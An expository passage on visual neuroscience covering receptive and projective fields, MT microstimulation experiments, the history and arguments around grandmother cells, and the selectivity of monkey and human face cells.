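Two cells can have the same receptive field and different projective fields. For example, two hidden units with identical input weights might both respond best to a vertical bar. The first excites an output unit for "convex" and inhibits one for "concave", while the second excites an output unit for "bends most from left to right". Every stimulus produces the same response in both, so no experiment that only measures their tuning could distinguish them.

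Mapping the projective field would not be enough by itself to show what a cell is for, though. Lehky and Sejnowski could interpret the hidden units' connections because they had decided what each output unit stood for. In the brain, the function of the next cells along is usually in question too. A cell's function is easier to work out when its pathway reaches something whose meaning is clear, such as a toad's snap.

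### One firing rate, many stimuli

The second premise also has trouble with firing rates. As the weighted-sum model of a simple cell showed, a faint version of the preferred stimulus can produce the same response as a strong version of another. This applies to angles as well as shapes. Suppose that

response = strength of the line × cos²(angle between the line and the cell's preferred angle).

For a cell that prefers vertical lines, a vertical line of strength 10 gives a response of 10. A line of strength 40 tilted by 60 degrees also gives 10, because the tilt reduces the response to a quarter (40 × 0.25). This cell's response alone therefore can't distinguish the two lines, but adding two more cells with different preferences removes the ambiguity.

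| Line | Cell preferring vertical | Cell preferring 45° to the right | Cell preferring horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint (10), vertical | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong (40), tilted 60° to the right | 10 | 37 | 30 |
| Strong (40), tilted 60° to the left | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The responses of the vertical and horizontal cells add up to the strength of the line, and their ratio gives the size of the tilt. The diagonal cell's response shows which way the line tilts. If a later stage classified a line as vertical whenever the vertical cell fired, it would be wrong about two of the three lines, but the cell's response is useful for all three when compared with the others.

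Sejnowski and Lehky compare this kind of code to colour vision. Each of the eye's three types of colour receptor responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so its response alone is ambiguous, but the relative activity of all three lets people distinguish a great many colours. The comparison has limits, because three responses cannot determine four unknowns, such as the strengths and angles of two crossing lines.

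Some evidence suggests that human vision compares cells in this way. Mollon describes how, after someone stares at a grating for a while, slightly finer gratings look finer than they are and slightly coarser ones look coarser. The effect is greatest for gratings whose spatial frequency differs from the original's by half an octave to an octave (an octave is a doubling). The original grating looks fainter, but its stripes do not appear to change in width.

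The usual explanation is that staring at a grating tires the cells that prefer its frequency. A grating of a neighbouring frequency then most strongly activates cells that prefer a frequency slightly further from the first. On this account, the apparent width of the stripes depends on the cells' relative activity, so a change in one group of cells can alter the appearance of a grating that other cells prefer.

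### Marr's objection and Barlow's reply

David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the trouble with feature detectors went beyond ambiguous firing rates. In an imagined conversation at the end of his book *Vision*, part of which appears in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, Marr argued that descriptions of cells leave out the theory of the computation, which explains what the visual system has to compute and why. A researcher who finds a cell that prefers hands, for instance, does not learn from it how to build a machine that recognises hands.

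Marr also complained that people treated simple cells as both weighted sums and feature detectors. A weighted sum can help to find an edge, but finding it takes a further step, such as locating the point where the sum is greatest. Marr did not object to detector names as such, and proposed that simple cells detect "zero-crossings", places where a filtered version of the image changes sign. But he based that name on a theory of how to find sharp changes in an image, not just on the stimulus that made the cells fire most.

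Barlow's view was more careful than the three-step argument. In 1972 he set out five "dogmas" about nerve cells and perception. According to the first, as Marr quotes it, a complete enough description of a cell covers the activity it transmits to other cells as well as its responses to them, so it already includes something like the projective field. The fifth is closer to the second premise, because it links a high firing rate to high certainty that a cell's "trigger feature" is present. But Barlow was writing there about high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as a word does, so V1 cells are not a fair test of the fifth dogma.

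Barlow's strongest reply is that nothing else in the brain looks at the cells and interprets them, so whatever an animal perceives must depend on the signals cells pass to one another. Marr agreed, but unlike Barlow, he thought a full description of the cells would not be enough to understand what they do. The shading network supports Marr, because its builders knew every weight and still needed to know what the outputs stood for.

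Later experiments supported Barlow's confidence in single cells. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, studied the middle temporal area (MT) of rhesus monkeys, where more than 90% of cells are selective for the direction of movement. Each monkey watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. In one session, the monkey could answer correctly 82% of the time when 6.1% of the dots moved together.

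The researchers then calculated how well an observer could judge the direction of motion by watching only one MT cell and an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. The observer always chose the direction preferred by whichever cell fired more. With the cell recorded in that session, the observer needed 4.4% of the dots to move together, which was not statistically different from the monkey's threshold. Of 60 cells, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's.

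The researchers made conditions favourable for these cells by matching the dots to each cell's preferred direction and speed. Even so, a single cell can carry about as much information as the monkey's judgements require, but the monkey's brain could base those judgements on other cells.

### Ewert's five questions

Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* sets a more demanding standard by listing five questions to ask about a cell that seems selective for some feature. The toad's T5.2 cells, which prefer worm-like stripes, do well on all five.

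| Question | T5.2 cells |
|---|---|
| Do the cells respond best to the stimulus that triggers the behaviour? | Yes, they prefer stripes that move like worms |
| Does their firing match the behaviour of a freely moving toad? | Yes, it rises sharply before the toad turns or snaps, and stops during the snap |
| Does their firing change when the toad is inattentive? | Yes, a worm produces only weak firing, though still more than an antiworm |
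| Does electrical stimulation of the area trigger the behaviour? | Yes, the toad tries to catch prey as if it could see some |
| If an experimenter alters the cells' selectivity, does the behaviour alter too? | Yes, after pretectal damage, both the cells and the toad stop distinguishing worms from antiworms |

Only the first question is about the preferred stimulus, and it also requires the stimulus to matter to the animal. Most of the evidence for calling V1 cells edge detectors answers at most this first question.

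Ewert argues that if the answers are all positive, we should prefer the view that signals converge on selective cells, which pass the result to the systems that control movement. The alternative is that recognition depends on a pattern spread over huge numbers of cells. The evidence is less decisive than this suggests, because electrical stimulation affects many cells at once and the pretectal damage also changed the responses of other tectal cells. The results make a good case that T5.2 cells take part in recognising prey, but recognition might still depend on comparing activity across a group of them, as in the example with three lines.

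Ewert thinks "worm detector" is misleading but accepts "prey detector". The toad's behaviour defines what counts as prey, whereas "worm" is just the experimenter's name for a stripe.

### Stimulating motion cells in monkeys

Parker and Newsome (1998) argue that the only direct way to find out how part of the brain is involved in perception is to examine what it contributes to a particular perceptual task. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this in 1990 by electrically stimulating MT cells during the moving-dot task.

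Most of the experiments described so far controlled what reached the eye and measured a cell's response. Such recordings of tuning cannot reveal the effects of the cell's outputs. Experimenters can test those effects by stimulating cells and measuring what the animal does.

The experiment was possible because neighbouring MT cells tend to prefer the same direction. The researchers looked for sites where this preference stayed constant over at least 0.15 millimetres. On half of the trials, chosen at random, they passed a weak current through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible. If the monkey's brain treats firing at an "upward" site as evidence of upward movement, the current should make the monkey report "up" more often, however the dots are moving.

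Newsome and colleagues report that the current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it shifted the monkey's judgements towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. If shifts had been equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least 29 going that way would have been about 1 in 35 million. The effect was equivalent to having an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction at one site, and an extra 20.1% at another.

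Several findings suggest that the current did not simply push the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights. The position of the lights varied from site to site along with the cells' preferred directions. The effect became much weaker or disappeared when the dots lay outside the stimulated cells' receptive fields. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

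Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions* that stimulation also made monkeys quicker to choose the stimulated cells' preferred direction. When monkeys in other experiments could report any direction instead of choosing between two, cells with widely different preferred directions jointly influenced the answer, so the brain does not simply follow the most active group.

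Damage to MT provided separate evidence. After a small injection of a nerve poison, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots to move together before it could judge their direction, but only on the side of its view that the damaged area served. It could still judge the angle of faint, stationary gratings there as well as before. Other areas can evidently support some judgments of motion, because this monkey recovered within a week and another that lost the whole of MT on one side had a smaller, though permanent, impairment.

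The results support the fairly specific claim that the firing of these cells counts as evidence for their preferred direction when a monkey judges moving dots. The researchers chose dots that suited MT, and they said their results did not imply that most motion perception depends on it. At 32 sites the current had no significant effect. The current also acted on clusters of cells, so the experiment doesn't show what any single cell contributes.

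Newsome and colleagues suggested testing in the same way whether orientation-selective cells influence judgements of a contour's angle. A version of this test could also help decide whether such cells in V1 serve to detect edges or shading. Experimenters could electrically stimulate cells that prefer vertical bars while a monkey judged either the angle of an outline or the curvature of a smoothly shaded surface. If the stimulation altered only the judgements of curvature, "edge detector" would be a poor name for what those cells do in these tasks, even if an edge made them fire most. Researchers now do something similar with AI models when they turn up a named feature to see what changes.

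## The grandmother cell: the idea and the arguments

Unlike the frog's convexity fibres and the cat's simple cells, the grandmother cell had a name and a theory before anyone had recorded from a cell that might fit. Jerome Lettvin, who led the frog experiments, coined the name in a comic story for his students. The theory came from the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, whose proposal Lettvin had not heard of.

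### Lettvin's surgeon

Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, gives the story from a letter that Lettvin sent to Barlow in 1995. In it, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Ural mountains, believes that specific cells contain specific ideas. He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down, seen from behind or drawn as a caricature. He is writing up his results and expecting a Nobel prize when Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, walks in. The surgeon removes all of Portnoy's mother cells.

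Afterwards Portnoy remembers his father, but not who his father married. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still understands what a mother is and has lost only the memory of his own. Akakhievitch goes on to study grandmother cells.

The abstract of Gross's article dates the story to 1967, but the text says "around 1969". The later date is almost certainly right, because Roth's novel came out in 1969 and the abstract places Konorski's work, which appeared as a book in 1967, "a few years earlier" than the story. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) also gives 1969. The wording is less certain than the date, since Lettvin wrote the letter about 26 years after the lecture.

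Although the story is a joke, it is fairly specific. Thousands of cells represent one idea, they respond in the same way to any view, and the memory depends on them. However, the story confuses one particular mother with mothers in general. The surgeon looks for cells that respond to "a mother", but removing them makes Portnoy forget only his own. Barwich points out that later writers often failed to distinguish a cell for *my* grandmother from a cell for grandmothers in general.

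The name spread fast, and by 1973 the physiologist Colin Blakemore was writing of a "great debate" about grandmother cells. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such cells existed but admitted that they had no good alternative.

### Konorski's gnostic units

In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), Konorski predicted in earnest that single neurons high in the visual system would respond to faces, hands, animate objects, places and emotional expressions. He called them gnostic units, from the Greek for knowledge, and thought that units for the same kind of thing were grouped together in "gnostic fields".

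Konorski started from the hierarchy described by Hubel and Wiesel, who had written in 1965 that it was "anyone's guess" how far such analysis could be carried. He guessed that it extended to whole objects. He argued that there had to be further stages because people and animals perceive faces and things, and do not notice the lines and corners that drove the cells recorded so far.

According to Gross, Konorski combined this with evidence from brain damage. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight, so the top of the hierarchy might be there. Some people with brain damage could still see but could no longer recognise faces, or some other kind of thing, which suggested that each kind had a separate field.

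The evidence from brain damage supports Konorski's fields much better than his units. Destroying a face region would abolish face recognition whether each cell in it stood for one face or all the cells represented each face jointly. Brain imaging has since revealed specialised regions much like those he predicted, but this doesn't show what single cells do. His claims about single cells relied on extending the hierarchy, and physiologists soon found that even its early stages were less orderly than Hubel and Wiesel had thought. He also assumed that a perception that feels like one thing must depend on one kind of cell, which doesn't follow.

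### Identical copies and shared cells

Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Originally the stimulus could come through any sense, so a grandmother's voice would count as well as her face, but most later writers have meant only visual stimuli. A perfect grandmother cell would have a hit rate and a precision of 100% for one person.

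Under this definition, there might be one such cell for each person, or thousands with identical responses. The usual alternative is population coding, in which the pattern of activity across many cells identifies the person, and each cell takes part in the patterns for many people. Sparse coding means only that few cells are active at a time. A sparse code can consist of grandmother cells or be a population code in which a few active cells jointly identify the person.

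These arrangements differ enormously in how many things they could represent. The table shows the limits for 1,000 cells, each either on or off.

| Arrangement | Cells active for one thing | Share of all things that activate a given cell | Most things 1,000 cells could represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per thing | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Twenty identical cells per thing | 20 | 2% | 50 |
| Sparse population code, any 20 cells | 20 | 2% | About 3 × 10⁴¹ |
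| Dense population code, any 500 cells | 500 | 50% | About 3 × 10²⁹⁹ |

A real brain could use only a small fraction of the patterns in the last two rows, because patterns that differ by a cell or two would be easy to confuse. In both middle rows, 20 cells fire when the grandmother appears, so counting active cells is not enough to determine which arrangement a brain uses. Identical copies always fire together, whereas the cells in a population code fire in different combinations for other people.

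Sparse firing is also common in places where nobody expects grandmother cells, such as V1, where cells respond to small patches of an image. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports, from direct measurements in monkeys, that only about 0.5% of the cells responded to a given natural image at more than half their maximum rate.

Nor does a high score for sparseness make a cell a grandmother cell. A common index, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes from Vinje and Gallant, is

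S = (1 − (mean rate)² / mean of the squared rates) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of stimuli. S is 0 for a cell that fires equally to all of them and 1 for a cell that fires to only one. Imagine a cell that fires at 10 impulses a second to the grandmother and 1 to each of nine other people. It scores 0.74. A cell that fires at 10 to both the grandmother and the postman, and is silent for the other eight, scores 0.89, although nobody could tell from its firing which of the two was at the door.

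### Popes and cardinals

The psychologist William James had suggested a more extreme idea in 1890, that consciousness is attached to one central or "pontifical" cell, which all the other cells influence. This cell would stand for everything a person is aware of, whereas a grandmother cell stands for one thing. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected James's idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell", which is close to a dense population code.

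In his 1972 paper on single cells and perception, Barlow took a position in between. He thought it would take a small number of cells, rather than one, to represent all the aspects of something a person sees. He called these "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them.

His second dogma, in the list that Information Philosopher reprints, is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of his word-like high-level neurons. The sight of a grandmother might therefore activate one cell for an old woman, another for white hair and another for a smile, much as a sentence describes her in a few words. Each of these cells would deserve its own name, but none would be a grandmother cell, because the smile cell would also fire for other people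 who smile.

Barlow seems to have changed his mind about the term. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as writing in 2009 that grandmother cells exist and can "now be recorded from and studied reliably". But by then he was describing them as high-level neurons that respond selectively to some changes and ignore others, a description many cardinal cells would fit.

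### Too many things to recognise

When Zimmer (2009) retold Lettvin's story in *Discover* magazine, the majority view was that grandmother cells did not exist. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, had just challenged that view in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He defended the claim that a neuron codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else, though several neurons may code for the same thing. Plaut and McClelland published the main reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, the next year. Both had helped develop models of the mind that use distributed representations, another name for population codes.

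The oldest objection to grandmother cells is that the brain has too few cells. It assumes that each thing a person can tell apart needs its own cell, and that there are more such things than available cells. Plaut and McClelland asked whether it made sense to have cells for one of the tulips on McClelland's dining table, or for the piece of toast Bowers ate on a particular morning in February 2009.

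In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers rejects the first assumption, saying that nobody ever proposed cells for unfamiliar things. McClelland needs a cell for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and the combination of cells active at all levels of the visual system can represent how this particular tulip looks. That answers the objection, but it leaves much of vision to a population code and limits grandmother cells to identifying familiar things.

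A better counting argument uses an estimate that Plaut and McClelland cite for the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated in 2008 that about 2 in every 1,000 cells there respond to each familiar thing. The region has about a billion cells, so about 2 million respond to each thing. If each cell responded to only one thing, the region could represent only about 500 things, and most people know far more. Cells must therefore respond to more than one thing, and Quian Quiroga's group estimated 50 to 150 things per cell.

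The estimate of 2 million cells per thing is the weak point, because the researchers deliberately showed people pictures of things they knew well, which may activate more cells than most things do. For the region to have room for 20,000 things, the true figure would have to be 40 times lower. With Lettvin's figure of 18,000 cells per thing, it would have room for about 55,000. Bowers's theory is also mainly about visual recognition, which depends on other regions, although Plaut and McClelland expected cells in those regions to be shared even more widely.

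### When cells die

Another objection is that neurons die. If each thing had only one cell, people should suddenly forget one relative while remembering the rest, but they do not.

Identical copies of each cell easily solve this problem. Suppose that someone knows 50,000 things and one in ten of their cells dies at random. If a single cell represented each thing, the person would lose about 5,000 of them. The chance of losing any particular thing would be one in 10 billion if ten identical cells represented it.

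However, strokes and diseases do not kill cells at random. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, argue that the copies should lie close together, because cells with similar preferences usually do. Local damage, or the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, should then sometimes destroy all of someone's grandmother cells and little else. They found no report of a patient who had lost knowledge of only one familiar person or object. A review of 79 patients with selective losses of knowledge described whole categories being lost, most often living things.

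This is evidence against tightly packed copies, but it is weaker than it looks. If cells with similar preferences are neighbours, the cells for a grandmother should lie beside those for other familiar faces. Damage that destroyed all of her cells would then usually destroy many of the others, leaving the patient unable to recognise many people. A patient who failed to recognise just one acquaintance might also never see a neurologist.

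### New and similar things

People recognise toast they have never seen before. A cell that responds only to one known piece of toast cannot explain this, so the theory has to include cells for classes of things as well as for individuals. Plaut and McClelland think the theory fails here, because toast varies in its bread, its slicing, how brown it is and whether it has butter, jam or Marmite on it. However many cells the theorist adds, two pieces of toast that activate the same cell will still differ in some way that matters on some occasion.

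The theorist could instead give each remembered piece of toast its own cell and have all these cells help recognise the next piece. The knowledge needed to recognise that piece would then be spread over many cells, which contradicts the theory.

In a population code, similar things activate overlapping sets of cells. In a code with six cells, for example, the grandmother might activate cells 1, 2 and 3, her sister cells 1, 2 and 4, and toast cells 5 and 6. A later cell that has learned to respond to the grandmother's pattern will respond two thirds as strongly to her sister's and not at all to toast's. What the brain has learned about the grandmother therefore partly carries over to her sister. If each of the three had its own cells, which responded to nothing else, the code would represent the grandmother as no more similar to her sister than to toast.

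Bowers allows a grandmother cell to respond weakly to similar things, and says the brain identifies the grandmother only when the cell's firing passes a threshold. The weak responses could supply the missing similarity. But if later cells use them to identify the sister, the grandmother cell helps represent someone else, which Bowers's definition rules out. His version therefore requires later cells to ignore the weak responses when they identify other people.

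Researchers also disagree about whether class cells count as grandmother cells. In a comment on Bowers's post, Max Coltheart objected that a grandmother is a single person, so a cell for a category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell. Roy counts cells for animals or houses as evidence for grandmother cells. On Roy's definition there is plenty of evidence, but it doesn't bear on whether any cell stands for one person. Barwich treats the whole idea as an instructive failure, partly because the term never acquired a settled meaning. Roy (2020) disputes that verdict in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*.

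### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Bowers wrote in 2009 that the critical question is whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland complained that he never defined "codes for". They suggested that the phrase referred to where the brain keeps its knowledge of a thing, and explained the difference between coding and responding with a model of reading that McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981.

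The model has a unit for each letter in each position and, above these, a unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and weakly activates the unit for "blue". An experimenter recording from the "blue" unit would therefore find that it responds to several words. But if the unit for "time" is deleted, the model no longer treats "time" as a word, even though it still recognises all four letters. The model's knowledge of a word is therefore in one unit's connections, even though the word activates many units.

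The model also shows that whether a unit is a "grandmother" unit depends on the set of items being considered. Each letter unit is a grandmother unit for letters, because it stands for one letter, but not for words, because it takes part in the patterns for many words.

If Bowers meant this, recordings of highly selective cells, which supplied most of his evidence, cannot establish his claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what the cell's signals do downstream, as with the two hidden units that had the same receptive field but different projective fields.

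### Cells that make no difference

Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they do anything. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. One extra output is connected only to a small lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. The lamp indicates the choice perfectly, but removing it would not change what the machine serves.

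A grandmother cell might be like the lamp, with no route to the cells that control what a person says or does. At the other extreme, nearly all the signals for "Hi, Grandma" might have to pass through it. Thomas and French favour an arrangement in which grandmother cells connect to the output, but so do so many broadly tuned cells that losing the grandmother cells would make little or no difference.

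Their main evidence comes from a 2002 analysis by Thomas, Marc Van Hulle and Rufin Vogels of 219 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had learned to sort about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things. A computer program used the cells' responses to classify the pictures as trees or non-trees with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when the 57 cells that responded to only one of the two categories were left out, but it fell a great deal without 49 cells that responded to both and preferred one.

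However, the 57 cells were poor candidates for the name. None responded to every picture in its preferred category, and on average they responded to only 15% of the pictures. A true tree cell would respond to all the trees, and the program could have sorted the pictures from that cell alone. The analysis also left cells out rather than silencing them in the monkey, so the result shows that the broadly tuned cells carried enough information for the task, but not which cells the monkey's brain relied on.

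### What would settle it

No recording can prove that a cell responds to only one thing, and the number of stimuli tested matters more than one might expect. Suppose a cell responds to a random 0.2% of the things a person knows, or 40 out of 20,000. After finding one of them, an experimenter who tries 100 other pictures has an 82% chance of seeing no further response. The experimenter would need to try about 1,500 pictures for a 95% chance of finding a second.

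Each version of the idea still makes predictions that experiments could contradict.

| Version | Finding that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per thing | Silencing one cell abolishes recognition of one person and nothing else | Several cells share the same responses, or recognition survives the loss of the cell |
| Many identical cells per thing | A group of cells always fires together, for one familiar thing out of thousands | Members of the group fire separately, or strongly to other familiar things |
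| Bowers's version | Silencing such a group impairs recognition of that thing alone | Later cells use the group's weaker responses to identify other things |
| Barlow's cardinal cells | A few cells fire for each thing, and each has a describable meaning of its own | The things that activate a typical cell have nothing in common |
| Population code without grandmother cells | The pattern identifies the person, but no single cell does | Single cells identify people as reliably as the whole population does |
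| Grandmother cells that make no difference | Silencing all the cells for a person leaves recognition intact | Silencing them impairs it |

Finding a grandmother cell would be evidence against the first version. If only one cell in a billion were for a given person, an electrode that samples 100 cells would have a one in 10 million chance of including it. An experimenter who finds such a cell can therefore be fairly sure that there are others.

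The choice of stimuli matters as well. Bowers, Martin and Gale complain in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that critics have not tested how the brain identifies familiar things. This objection is fair, because no version of the theory predicts a dedicated cell for a stranger's face. But defenders also need to be strict about labels. If a cell for someone's grandmother also fires to her sister, they may be tempted to rename it a cell for "the old ladies in the family", and they could broaden the label again after a third response. To make the theory falsifiable, experimenters would have to fix the label before showing the rest of the pictures.

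## Face cells and concept cells tested on wider sets of images and on film

Konorski had predicted cells for hands as well as faces. Charles Gross, who later traced the history of the grandmother cell, and his colleagues soon found a monkey cell that seemed to prefer hands. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) describes recordings from 263 cells in or beside the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of 17 anaesthetised monkeys. The team began with much the same stimuli as Hubel and Wiesel, mostly slits of light that swept across a screen.

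### A hand at the screen

One cell did not respond to any light stimulus, so the researchers waved a hand at the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours trying paper cutouts. When they ranked the shapes by how strongly the cell fired, the order matched how much each shape looked to the researchers like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and did not match any simple physical property. The cell fired much more strongly to fingers pointing upwards or sideways, as a monkey usually sees its own, than to fingers pointing down.

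The upside-down hand is a useful control because it has the same area and outline as the upright one. The cutouts are therefore good evidence that this cell preferred something handlike to the other shapes. They provide little evidence of how often it would fire to leaves, branches or other animals. Gross and colleagues called their usual stimuli "impoverished" compared with what matters to a monkey. Only three of their cells preferred handlike shapes. At least three others responded better to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces and trees, than to the standard stimuli, but the researchers never found out which features were responsible.

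Later surveys confirmed that some IT cells are selective for faces or hands. Desimone and colleagues (1984) found that these responses depended on the arrangement of many features and persisted when the picture changed size or position. Many other IT cells were selective for shape, colour or texture.

A cell labeled a face cell could still turn out to respond to other kinds of stimuli. In one early set of recordings, physiologists found 50 monkey cells that responded to faces and hardly at all to gratings, simple shapes or other complex objects. But 32 of them also responded to some arousing or frightening sights, which testing more neutral objects would not have revealed. That left 18 cells that were selective for faces.

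### A region full of face cells

For years, physiologists found that at most 20 to 30% of the cells in any part of the temporal lobe were face-selective. In 2006 Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and their colleagues reported a region where nearly every cell seemed face-selective. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow, to find "face patches" that responded more to faces than to other things. They then lowered electrodes into one of these patches in two monkeys.

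The monkeys saw 96 pictures, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. Of the cells that responded to any picture, 97% were face-selective, meaning that their responses to faces and to other objects differed by at least a factor of two. This figure includes some cells that faces inhibited, and it falls to 90% if we count only cells that faces excited. The average ratio between the two responses was 19 to 1 in one monkey and 14 to 1 in the other.

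The few other objects that strongly affected the face cells were round, including a clock and an apple, which suggests that the cells respond to shapes that faces share with other objects. The cells still preferred faces when the researchers tested them with unfamiliar faces, cartoon faces, headless bodies and hundreds of natural images. The original test with 96 pictures had therefore found a real and strong preference, although a sixth of the pictures were faces and most of the objects were easy to tell from a face.

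Recordings from people are more mixed. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron* reports on two patients who watched a rapid stream of objects with faces at regular intervals. In one patient, 51 of 52 visually responsive cells were face-selective, and in the other, 110 of 127 were. Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, compared faces with places in a similar region. They found 19 cells that responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both.

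These results are compatible, because a cell that fires strongly to faces and moderately to buildings still passes a test of face selectivity.

### Faces in natural scenes

Most experiments on face cells presented each face alone. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, instead showed two monkeys large photographs of scenes. Each monkey stared at a fixed point while the researchers moved the photograph so that different parts of it fell on the cells' small receptive fields. This let them map which parts of the scene made the cells fire.

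The cells fired most to faces, as expected of face cells. But cells in the middle face patch also responded to places where a face should have been. They fired when an object such as a box hid a person's face, and when a mask, basket or paper bag covered it. These responses came later than responses to visible faces. In one monkey, firing to a visible face differed detectably from firing to the rest of the picture after 92 milliseconds, and firing to a hidden face did so after 119 milliseconds.

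To check whether bodies were responsible, the researchers put the same object into a photograph twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells fired more to the object above the body. A body did not change the response to an ordinary face, so bodies seem to matter only when the face is missing or ambiguous. When the researchers turned headless bodies to different angles, the cells usually fired most when the body was positioned so that the missing head would have fallen on the receptive field. The cells therefore did not simply have a second receptive field for bodies just below the first. They sometimes responded to feet, especially when the body was upside down.

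Whether these responses are mistakes depends on what "face cell" means. A man with a bag over his head still has a face, so the response is correct if the cell signals where faces are, but mistaken if it signals visible facial features. In everyday life, what sits on a pair of shoulders is nearly always a head, so using the body as a cue should add few false alarms. The pasted objects trigger the cells because they appear where a head would normally be.

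Unaltered photographs are a better guide to false alarms. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) recorded from five monkeys while showing them 700 photographs of people, animals, food, sport and other scenes, most without prominent faces. They measured face selectivity with d′, the difference between the average response to pictures with prominent faces and the average response to pictures with no faces or animals, divided by the typical spread of responses within each group.

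The d′ scores allow a rough estimate of precision. Suppose both groups of responses have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and a response counts as "face" if it is above the midpoint between their averages. If one photograph in ten has a prominent face, the average d′ scores correspond to the following precision values.

| Recording site | Average d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
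|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, one monkey | 0.15 | 53% | 47% | 11% |
| Middle face patch, first monkey | 1.46 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Middle face patch, second monkey | 2.12 | 86% | 14% | 40% |
| Anterior face patch, first monkey | 2.30 | 87% | 13% | 44% |
| Anterior face patch, second monkey | 3.71 | 97% | 3% | 77% |

A later stage of the brain could improve precision by ignoring weaker responses. With a d′ of 2.12, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 2% would raise precision to about 75%, but the unit would miss nearly half the faces.

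These estimates probably overstate how well the face label fits. The d′ comparison left out animals, which are among the things most likely to cause false alarms, and the researchers averaged responses over repeated showings. Each recording could also include several neighbouring cells. Still, the label does much better than chance on ordinary photographs, and very well in one monkey.

A larger collection of objects can also make a face patch look less uniform. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. Only 54.5% of 310 cells in the middle patch had a d′ of at least 0.2. Even that is a low threshold, since a cell at that level would correctly classify only about 54% of pictures in an equal mix of faces and objects. The pictures explain only part of the gap between this result and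 the 97% reported in 2006. The two groups also used different electrodes and different definitions of selectivity, and may have sampled different parts of the patch.

### What the weaker responses contain

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, found that face cells' weak responses to other objects are quite orderly. They showed monkeys hundreds of objects and recorded from cells in and around the face patches. From a cell's responses to non-face objects alone, they could predict how strongly it would prefer faces. If face cells only detected faces, those responses should be little more than noise. Colour and simple shape did not explain the link between the responses and the preference for faces, but features from an artificial network trained to recognise general objects did.

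Each image can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, each measuring a visual feature. A face cell fires more the further an image lies in one particular direction. Faces lie far in that direction, clocks lie less far, and chairs may lie in the opposite direction. On this account, the cell responds most to faces because they have a lot of what it measures, and it responds to clocks because they have some of the same thing.

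Other experiments suggest that what excites a face cell can differ from what makes something look like a face to people. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022) used an algorithm to evolve images that strongly activated face cells. Human participants gave these images low ratings for how face-like they were and consistently judged them distinct from real faces.

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight monkeys 100 objects with illusory faces, such as the "face" on the front of a car, and 100 similar objects without them. Face cells responded slightly more to the objects with illusory faces (average d′ of 0.3 in central IT and 0.53 further forward). Human ratings of how easily each object could pass for a face explained at most about 2% of the variance in the responses.

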